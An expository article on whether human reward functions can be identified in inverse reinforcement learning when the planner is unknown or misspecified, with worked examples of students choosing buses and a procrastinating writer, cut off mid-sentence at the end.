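# Identifiability of human goals when they are learned together with a planner

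## The problem of inferring goals from imperfect actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives actions numerical scores, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what natural systems optimise. Economists had worked on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

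Inferring an agent's goals from its actions requires an account of how the agent gets from goals to actions. When a chess player gives up her queen, an observer who thinks she is a grandmaster suspects a sacrifice, while one who thinks she is a beginner suspects a blunder. Most people in most situations fall somewhere between these two skill levels, and nobody has a full description of how they plan. One possible solution is to learn how they plan from the same actions used to infer their goals.

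### States, policies and planners

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a formal description of decisions made in steps. Take a student with a paper due tomorrow. A *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, such as the number of pages written and the hours left. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as writing all evening or going to bed. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, an evening of writing might have a four-in-five chance of finishing the paper. States, actions and transition probabilities together make up a *world model*. What she wants is represented separately by the *reward function* $r(s,a)$, which gives a number to each state and action, negative for lost sleep and positive for a finished paper. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later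 rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which she picks an action in each state. An observer who watches her for long enough can learn her policy but never observes her reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the *planner* as a function that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, add the world model as a second input and write $\pi = D(w, r)$, so that the same planner $D$ can produce different policies $\pi$ in different environments $w$. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a *planner-reward pair*, or a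 *decomposition* of the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair *compatible* with the policy.

### Why infer a reward function at all

A machine that has to act in the student's place could copy her actions without inferring her goals. Behavioural cloning does this with ordinary supervised learning. It fits a function from states to actions using a record of what the demonstrator did, so the designer doesn't have to specify a planner.

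But a copied policy may not transfer to a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a clone that imitates the expert in states the expert has visited and acts at random in all others. In a new environment, this clone can behave meaninglessly and may violate constraints that the old environment lacked. A reward function can in principle transfer, because a machine can use it to compute a new plan under the new transition probabilities.

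How well an inferred reward transfers to new environments depends on the environments in which the demonstrator was observed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested the results on 1,000 environments with unfamiliar transition probabilities. It recorded the worst *regret*, the value lost by following one policy when a better one was available. In one set of tests, cloning from a single environment had a worst regret of 0.15, and IRL from a single environment did slightly worse, at 0.18. IRL that rotated through ten environments reduced this to 0.03. An imitation method built for varied environments had a worst regret of 0.05, but in a second set of tests, where the training environments differed from each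 other unevenly, its worst regret was 0.24, against 0.13 for the best IRL method. IRL therefore outperformed copying in these tests only when it had demonstrations from several environments. The learners were also given the demonstrator's planner, including its level of noise.

The other attraction of a reward function is the chance to do better than the person, whereas a clone reproduces her mistakes. *SPLASH!* (2025) argues for IRL on the grounds that a learner that recovers the demonstrator's true intentions can derive an optimal policy from suboptimal demonstrations. This is the more ambitious hope, and it depends much more on the planner, because the machine has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes and a record of her actions does not identify them.

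For some purposes, it hardly matters whether an inferred reward function matches what people want. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) considers tasks like driving, where an expert can show the right balance between speed, comfort and safety but would struggle to write it down as a formula. Google Maps has used IRL to learn a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report a 16–24% improvement in route quality. If the recommended routes are good, few people will ask whether the parameters match what drivers care about. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a wrong reward function is acceptable if the learner only has to imitate and the function helps it do so, but not if the learner is supposed to find out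 what someone wants.

### Boltzmann rationality

Ng and Russell assumed a planner that always finds the best policy. One slip is enough to refute that assumption, so most later work uses a softer one, *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality. The person takes better actions more often, without always taking the best:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

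$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$. In words: the value of an action is its immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states it might lead to.

Suppose the student who writes for an evening gets a reward of $-2$ from lost sleep and finishes the paper with probability 0.8. A finished paper gives a reward of 5 the next day, while going to bed gives 0 now and later. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q(\text{write}) = -2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 5 = 1.6$ and $Q(\text{bed}) = 0$.

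The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ sets how reliably she takes the better action. At $\beta = 1$ she writes with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.6})$, or about 83%. At $\beta = 0$ she is equally likely to take either action. As $\beta$ grows towards infinity, her behaviour approaches the optimal policy, as *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar et al., 2025) notes when defining the same planner.

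It is odd for a person who errs today to evaluate her options as if she will never err again. A common variant avoids this by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s',a')}$. The economists' models use this variant, as does maximum causal entropy IRL, a standard method. The two versions are the same for a single choice with no future.

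The formula also does not specify what the noise represents. IRL researchers often interpret it as error, or as a taste for varied behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead interpret the person as making the best choice every time, and her choices look random only because she knows something the observer does not. If the student goes to bed one evening, she may have made a mistake, or she may have a headache. The probabilities are the same either way, but a machine that "corrects" her would help if she had made a mistake and be a nuisance if she had a headache.

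### One choice, three explanations

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. Each choice has no effect beyond its immediate reward, so $Q$ equals that reward, $R_A$ or $R_B$. She picks A 73% of the time.

Under Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the odds of A against B is $\beta(R_A - R_B)$. The observed odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of that is 1. So

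$$\beta\,(R_A - R_B) = 1.$$

The record contains only that equation, and many planner-reward pairs satisfy it. The table lists three of them. Assuming each pair in turn is the true one, it gives the average regret per choice for a machine that always hands her A, one that always hands her B, and one that copies her 73% habit.

| Inverse temperature | $R_A - R_B$ | What she is like | Always A | Always B | Copy her |
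|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 1 | mildly prefers A, fairly reliable | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 10 | strongly prefers A, very erratic | 0 | 10 | 2.7 |
| $\beta = -1$ | −1 | prefers B, usually picks the worse option | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

All three fit perfectly. Watching her make another ten thousand choices would only estimate the 73% more precisely. Adding more options would not help either. With a third option C, the observer has two log odds but three unknowns, which are two reward differences and $\beta$. With $n$ options, the observer has $n-1$ log odds and $n$ unknowns. An observer can always multiply every reward difference by some number $k$ and divide $\beta$ by the same $k$ without changing any probability.

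In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) find the same trade-off in two-player zero-sum games. In their model, behaviour depends only on the ratio of payoff to temperature ($1/\beta$), so a very rational player with little at stake acts exactly like a very irrational one with a lot at stake. They get a unique answer by assuming that the overall size of the payoffs is known. Their temperature is positive by definition, which excludes the $\beta = -1$ pair.

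That pair is an instance of a general construction. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define a negated planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Given a reward function, $-p$ does what $p$ would do given the opposite one, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ yields the same policy as $(p, R)$. In multi-step problems, if $p$ plans to earn as much reward as possible, $-p$ plans just as competently to earn as little as possible.

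A person can reliably act against her own goals. For example, a smoker who wants to quit might still smoke on 73 days out of 100. Most people would say that she prefers not to smoke and that something goes wrong between her preference and her actions. But her record matches that of someone who mildly enjoys cigarettes.

### Identifiable and partially identified

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind in question would fix it uniquely, up to differences that do not matter. It is *partially identified* if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. In the example, an observer who knows that $\beta = 1$ can identify the reward difference as 1. An observer who knows only that $\beta$ is positive learns that she prefers A but not how strongly, so the difference is partially identified and could be any positive number. If $\beta$ may also be negative, the difference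 could be any number except zero.

Which differences between candidate rewards matter depends on how the rewards will be used. Adding 100 to both $R_A$ and $R_B$ changes no choice in this example, so it doesn't matter which version is right. Armstrong and Mindermann also treat the overall scale of the rewards as harmless, because rescaling doesn't change the order of preference. This is true for one person considered alone, but scale can matter when comparing people. Suppose two people each pick A 73% of the time, one with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 1, the other with $\beta = 0.1$ and a difference of 10, and there is only one A left. Who should get it depends on the scale of their rewards, which their choices don't reveal. Inferring the wrong sign does damage even with one person, as the "always A" column shows.

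### Does learning the planner help?

Researchers usually avoid the issue by picking a value for $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed $\beta$ as the standard approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an IRL method that also takes $\beta$ as given, and lists estimating it from the demonstrations as future work. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that some researchers do estimate $\beta$ jointly with the reward function.

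Even a well-chosen $\beta$ accounts only for random errors, but people also make systematic ones. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Since any hand-written list of such biases will be incomplete, they suggest learning the planning algorithm instead.

An observer who learns a person's planner and reward function from the same actions never ends up with fewer candidate reward functions than one who already knows the planner. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of planners the observer considers, and suppose she has watched a person with reward function $r$ follow policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ in environments $w_1, \dots, w_n$. A reward function $r'$ is a candidate for $r$ if some planner $D$ in $\mathcal{D}$ gives $D(w_i, r') = \pi_i$ in every environment. If the observer already knows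 the planner, $\mathcal{D}$ contains only that planner. Adding other planners to $\mathcal{D}$ can add candidates but can't remove any.

Nobody has the right planner, so the realistic comparison is with an observer who assumes a single wrong one, which is called *misspecification*. Her list of candidate reward functions may be short and fail to include the true one. A larger set of planners $\mathcal{D}$ is more likely to include the person's real planner, but it also makes the list longer. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that when $\mathcal{D}$ contains every function from reward functions to policies, the list contains every reward function.

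An observer can consider more than one planner without considering all of them. The same planner presumably lies behind many of a person's choices, so evidence about it from one choice can bear on another. If the observer knew that two other options differed by exactly 1 in reward, and the person chose the better one 73% of the time with the same $\beta$, then $\beta$ would have to be 1, and the observer could work out the difference in reward between A and B. The observer therefore needs restrictions on $\mathcal{D}$, and further data of this sort, that rule out enough candidates to be useful without ruling out the true one.

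## What actions reveal when the planner is known

Even an observer who knows a person's planner usually can't recover their reward function by watching them in one environment. She learns enough to predict and rank behaviour in that environment. To learn more, she has to watch the person in another environment or know part of the reward function beforehand.

### Perfect planners

Ng and Russell noticed in 2000 that every policy is optimal under a constant reward function. If a person who always plans perfectly gets 3 points whatever she does, she can't do better or worse, so any behaviour is consistent with her not caring about anything.

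They also described every other reward function that fits. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and list them in a vector $R$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities if the person takes action $a$ in every state, and $P_\pi$ the matrix if she follows her policy. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The vector $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total discounted reward she collects from each state onwards. The inequality therefore means that her chosen action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. By watching her, the observer gets a list of such inequalities. Every $R$ that satisfies them is a candidate, including $R = 0$, which satisfies them whatever she does.

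In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the way rewards are written down. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no optimal policy in any environment, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same goals in different units. They also count the constant reward function as representational ambiguity, since no experiment on a perfect planner can exclude it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the observer hasn't yet seen the person act in an environment that would distinguish two candidate reward functions, and observing the person in more environments can remove it.

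In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. This behavior could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another square y is also mildly rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. If the observer then builds walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, she learns that y is rewarding and roughly how rewarding it is.

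Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities needs few experiments. She first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose directly between pairs of states, testing many pairs at once and halving the list each time. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With $d$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments grows as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, she needs about twenty.

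Nobody has that much control over a person's surroundings, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. They also tested an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried. They prove that an observer who can use several mazes will do nearly as well as the best possible strategy by always picking the most informative maze next.

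### Noisy planners

Random errors actually help the observer. A perfect planner who slightly prefers the library to the beach acts exactly like one who strongly prefers it, whereas a Boltzmann planner's choice frequencies reflect the strength of the preference. Dividing the Boltzmann probabilities of two actions in the same state and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big).$$

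An observer who knows $\beta$ can work out every difference in $Q$ within a state, but not the level of $Q$ in any state. If the person chooses unevenly, she can also rule out a constant reward function, which would make every action equally likely. A reward function on $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|S||A|$ numbers, while the policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, one fewer per state, because the probabilities in each state have to sum to 1.

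*Potential shaping* describes exactly what those missing numbers can do. Pick any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward function to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The new $Q$ values are $Q_h(s,a) = Q(s,a) - h(s)$. To check this, substitute it into the Bellman equation for $r_h$. Subtracting $h(s')$ from every $Q$ value in the next state lowers the maximum there by $h(s')$, which cancels the $h(s')$ that the shaping added. That leaves

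$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - h(s) = Q(s,a) - h(s).$$

All the $Q$ values in a state shift by the same amount, so their differences, and therefore the policy, don't change. The argument also holds for the smoothed maximum, so it covers the maximum causal entropy planner too.

Shaping adds $\gamma h(s')$ to the person's reward when she moves to $s'$ and subtracts $h(s')$ one step later. Over a whole lifetime, these terms cancel except for $-h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the state she starts in, and her actions can't change that term. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every policy from a given start by the same amount, which preserves both her own policy and the ranking of policies in that environment.

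Are there other reward functions that fit? Not for the maximum causal entropy planner, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward function produces that policy with $v$ as its value function, the total (including a bonus for randomness) that the person expects from each state:

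$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

So the observer can choose any value function and find a reward function to match. A better algorithm wouldn't remove this ambiguity, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes as a fact about the model. The note credits the result to a 2002 paper by the economists Magnac and Thesmar.

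The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which gives $r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$ and always fits. In each state, the exponentials of $\beta r$ are the action probabilities, which sum to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state has value 0 and future value doesn't affect the choice of action. If the planner uses the ordinary maximum, the observer also has to subtract the log probability of the most likely action in each state from $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the log policy as a convenient representative of all the reward functions that fit.

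This reward function is a strange account of a person, though, because it describes someone who never looks ahead and likes each action to the extent that she tends to take it. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. An observer who uses this reward function has only copied the policy, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds a method on that fact. The method estimates the policy by ordinary classification, takes its logarithm as a first answer, and then shapes that answer until it satisfies an extra condition the analyst has imposed on the rewards. The data determine the first answer, but the final choice among the rewards that fit depends on the analyst's condition.

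### Two reasons to take the red bus

A small example shows when the difference matters. Every day, a student takes either the red bus, which goes to the library, or the blue bus, which goes to the beach. She spends the next day where she gets off. Her discount factor is 0.5, her inverse temperature is 1, and the observer knows both. She takes the red bus 73% of the time, wherever she starts from.

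Here are two reward functions that fit. The library reward gives her 2 for each day at the library, whichever bus she takes afterwards. The red-bus reward subtracts 1 when she rides the blue bus, regardless of where she is.

| Where she is | Bus she takes | Library reward | Red-bus reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Red | 2 | 0 |
| Library | Blue | 2 | −1 |
| Beach | Red | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | Blue | 0 | −1 |

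Under the library reward, the best plan from the library is worth $2 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 + \dots = 4$, and the best plan from the beach is worth $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The red bus is therefore worth $0.5 \times (4 - 2) = 1$ more than the blue bus, which gives the observed 73%. Under the red-bus reward, tomorrow's choices are the same wherever she gets off, so the buses differ only by the 1 she loses on the blue bus, which also gives 73%. The red-bus reward is the library reward shaped with $h = 4$ at the library and $h = 2$ at the beach. It also equals the log policy plus 0.31.

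Now the bus company swaps the routes, and the student knows. If she wants to be at the library, she switches to the blue bus and takes it 73% of the time. If she likes red buses, she stays on the red bus and spends most of her days at the beach. An observer who saw her choices only under the old routes can't tell which she will do. If a machine assumed she liked red buses and always put her on the red bus, but she actually wanted to be at the library, she would lose 2 in discounted reward, which is everything she could still have gained after today.

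A forecast about a subsidy can be safe even when a forecast about a new route is not. Suppose the company keeps the old routes but pays a bonus worth 1 for riding the blue bus. Both reward functions then imply that she picks each bus half the time. Adding a known amount to the rewards doesn't affect the shaping as long as the transitions stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite recent work in economics that identifies classes of "what if" questions that have the same answer under every reward function that fits.

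### How the standard planners compare

Skalse and Abate work out the ambiguity for the three planners that IRL researchers use most. They let rewards depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, so reward can also be moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing the policy, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. For Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy planners, two reward functions give the same policy exactly when they differ only by this change and potential shaping.

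| Planner | Does the policy fix the ranking of all policies in the same environment? | Does it fix the best policies there? | Does it fix the best policies after the transitions change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No, except with one state and two actions | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum causal entropy | Yes | Yes | No |

The "yes" for the optimal planner holds only if the person sometimes takes each action that is tied for best. If she never takes one of them, the observer can't tell whether it is equally good or worse, so her policy no longer determines even the set of best policies.

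For the two noisy planners, Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity unproblematic as long as the reward function is used only in the environment where the observer learned it. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees a small regret. However, if the transition probabilities change, even slightly and in only one state, reward functions that fit the person's actions equally well can be as much as 1 apart. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the person's actions have no effect on what happens next.

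It seems odd that a tiny change could do so much damage. The reason is that nothing limits the size of $h$. Suppose the observer has settled on $r_h$, with the shaping worked out for the old probabilities $T$, and the new probabilities are $T'$. In the new environment, $r_h$ leads to the same choices as

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(T(s' \mid s,a) - T'(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, h(s').$$

If $T$ and $T'$ are nearly equal, the extra term is small for a modest $h$, but a large enough $h$ makes it far larger than the true reward. This is a worst case. The risk is lower for an observer who has reason to think that rewards are moderate in size, though that reason can't come from the person's actions.

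### Watching the same goals in a second environment

Swapping the bus routes causes the trouble, but watching the student after the swap resolves it, because the observer then finds out what the student wants. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two people have the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors, and the observer knows both policies. The formula with $v$ then gives two expressions for the same reward function, one using the first person's value function $v$ and the other using the second person's, $\tilde v$. Setting them equal produces $|A||S|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the value functions, and therefore the reward function, up to a constant.

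"Enough" has a precise meaning. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Any other solution is a way of shaping the reward function that neither environment can detect. The old and new bus routes pass this test, so the student's behaviour under both would fix all four of her rewards up to a constant.

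Observing a second student with the same goals but a different discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards. If his discount factor is 0.8, he would take the red bus 83% of the time under the library reward and 73% of the time under the red-bus reward. He is more patient than the first student and cares more about where he ends up, so comparing the two separates the pleasure of the ride from the value of the destination.

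In practice, the two environments also can't be too similar. With discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51, the library reward implies 73.1% for one student and 73.5% for the other, and the observer would need tens of thousands of bus rides to detect the difference. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations may have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the estimated policies.

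The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. The test places the matrices $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ side by side, with one block of rows for each action $a$. Two demonstrators identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$. More demonstrators add more blocks. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the theorem requires. Two versions of a 100-square grid, which differed only in how often the agent slipped to a neighbouring square, also met the condition.

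Many realistic problems contain something the person can't influence, and then no number of demonstrators is enough to identify her goals fully. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any part of the state that evolves on its own, like the weather or the stock market. Suppose the student gets 5 extra points on every rainy day. She can't make it rain, so the points change none of her choices, and an observer can't learn from those choices whether she likes rain. This matters if the observer wants to know how well her life is going, but not if they only want to forecast her choices.

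Rolland and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement, that every reward function that fits the observed demonstrators also gives optimal behaviour in one particular new environment. This requirement is met under another rank condition, which amounts to saying that watching someone in the new environment would teach the observer nothing further about the reward. They tested this on a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent around. Four demonstrators, each with different winds, were enough to produce optimal behaviour under any other wind, although the reward function remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for full identification, but the observed firms still supplied enough information to predict investment when the fluctuations were much larger.

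Both theorems apply only if the demonstrators share a reward function, which is a strong assumption for two different people. Rolland and colleagues suggest using one person whose circumstances change. She is a better candidate, but the observer still has to assume that her goals stayed the same.

### Assuming part of the answer

Economists often have only one environment and can't wait for another. Their usual solution is an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward the analyst claims to know. That supplies one number per state, exactly as many as are missing. If $a_0$ is the anchor, the maximum causal entropy formula gives

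$$V(s) = r(s,a_0) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_0)\, V(s') - \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

Only $V$ is unknown here, so the analyst solves for it using one linear equation per state. She then calculates every other reward from the choice probabilities.

Some anchors are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading fiction published in instalments. Readers can stop at any point, and Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping, and all reward after it, to 0. Someone who abandons a story gets nothing more from it, so this seems reasonable, provided that whatever she does instead is worth the same no matter which chapter she stops at. They used the resulting reward function to forecast how readers would respond to different paywalls.

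Other anchors can be false even though they look just as harmless. Suppose an analyst sets the reward for riding the blue bus to 0 at both the library and the beach, thinking this only fixes a zero point. The equations then give 1 for riding the red bus in either place, which is the red-bus reward plus a constant. If the student is a library lover, the anchor is false, because a day at the library gives her 2 even if she leaves on the blue bus. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the data, because the model fits the student's behaviour perfectly, and she confidently predicts that the student will stay on the red bus after the routes change. Rawat and Rust give the same warning about anchors in general.

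Restricting the form of the reward function can also supply the missing numbers. If the observer knows that rewards depend only on where the student is, she can discard the red-bus reward. Adversarial IRL, a neural-network method by Fu and colleagues (2018), uses this idea by learning a reward term alongside a separate shaping term. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust recount, Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant after training. An imitation method whose learned reward depended on the old dynamics failed completely, while the reward from adversarial IRL let the ant learn to crawl. Fu and colleagues' proof that the method finds the true reward, up to a constant, covers only rewards that depend on the state alone and environments with no randomness. If the student does like red buses, the assumption is false, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the student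 likes the library.

In the firm example, Rolland and colleagues assumed that reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. Under that assumption, observing two demonstrators was enough to identify the reward function exactly, even though productivity still evolved on its own.

A deadline can similarly reveal one person's rewards in a single environment. Cao and colleagues consider someone whose rewards stay the same from day to day until a fixed last day, after which she gets a known final reward. If that final reward is 0 everywhere, a student who wants to be at the library has no reason to prefer either bus on the last day, so she takes each half the time. A student who likes red buses still takes the red one 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that such behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant if the person can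 reach every state and her actions lead to sufficiently varied histories.

That argument fails if her rewards can change from day to day, because a change in her behaviour might then come from a change in her rewards. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) deal with this by picking the explanation in which rewards change as few times as possible, and they prove that a fast algorithm finds it. Their algorithm can't show whether people's rewards really change that rarely.

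An observer who has no more data or plausible assumptions to add can still limit the harm from choosing the wrong reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the decision whose worst loss over all the remaining candidates is smallest. They note that most existing methods instead treat an arbitrary candidate as true. Suppose a machine has to choose the student's buses after the swap, and the library and red-bus rewards are the only two candidates. Always choosing the red bus loses 2 if she wants the library, and always choosing the blue bus loses 2 if she likes red buses. Tossing a coin every day loses 1 on average in either case, which is the smallest worst-case loss the machine can guarantee. If that is too much, the machine needs more information before it acts.

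### What more data cannot supply

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions. It also shows that when the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. But the paper scales the error in each direction in the space of weights by how strongly that direction affects behaviour. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover directions that have no effect on behaviour, and more demonstrations won't improve the estimate in those directions.

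All of these identification theorems take the planner as given. Cao and colleagues can recover the reward function up to a constant, including its scale, only because they assume that the observer knows $\beta$. If she doesn't, she can't separate $\beta$ from the size of the rewards, however many bus routes she watches. Comparing a patient and an impatient student requires knowing both discount factors. The route swap is informative only if the student has heard about it. If she hasn't, she will keep taking the red bus to get to the library, and an observer who assumes she knows about the swap will conclude that she likes red buses.

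Extra environments don't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner either. A student who hates the library and plans competently against her own interests takes the red bus before the swap and the blue bus after it, just as often as a student who loves the library. Cao and colleagues' theorem excludes her only because it assumes the planner pursues reward.

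## What happens when the assumed planner is wrong

An observer who assumes the wrong planner can misread a person's goals without noticing, as with the student who hadn't heard about the new bus routes.

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, write that an observer can misjudge a person's available actions, her information and her long-term plans. If he thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, he may conclude that she wanted to avoid it. If she walks to a closed café and he assumes she knew it was closed, he may conclude that she wanted a walk.

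Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that has the goal right but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it may be less accurate, so a learner that selects models only by predictive accuracy will choose the wrong one. It will then predict that she carries on with the boring task even when offered a shortcut to her goal.

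### A procrastinator who cares

Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which has utility −1, or waits, which has utility 0. If she works, she later gets a reward $R$ for the paper, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The observer knows the −1 and wants to infer $R$. Alice waits for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

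A perfect planner would write the paper on the first day if $R$ were above 1, and would never write it otherwise. Steinhardt and Evans first tried a model that adds random error to this planner and infers the amount of error along with $R$. If $R$ is above 1, working is always at least slightly better than waiting, so a noisy planner waits with a probability of at most 1/2 each day, and at most 1/64 for six days in a row. If $R$ is below 1, a fairly reliable planner waits nearly every time. After six days of waiting, the model therefore assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she wrote it on the last day, the model attributed the whole record to a high level of noise, and its estimate of $R$ after nine days of data was roughly the same as at the start.

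The other model allows that Alice may be a *hyperbolic discounter*, who gives what happens today far more weight than what happens tomorrow. Suppose working is worth $-1$ to her, the paper is worth 6, the reward arrives on day ten, and she divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$. On the first day, working now is worth $-1 + 6/10 = -0.4$ to her, while working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 6/10 = 0.1$, so she waits. The same comparison favours waiting every day until the ninth, when she can't put it off any longer and working is worth $-1 + 6/2 = 2$. This model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

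### Which wrong planners are harmless

Some wrong assumptions do less damage than Alice's observer suffered. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out which ones an observer can afford. Let $f$ be the planner the observer assumes and $g$ the planner the person uses, both in a fixed environment. If the person's reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ *$\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with* $g$ if four conditions hold:

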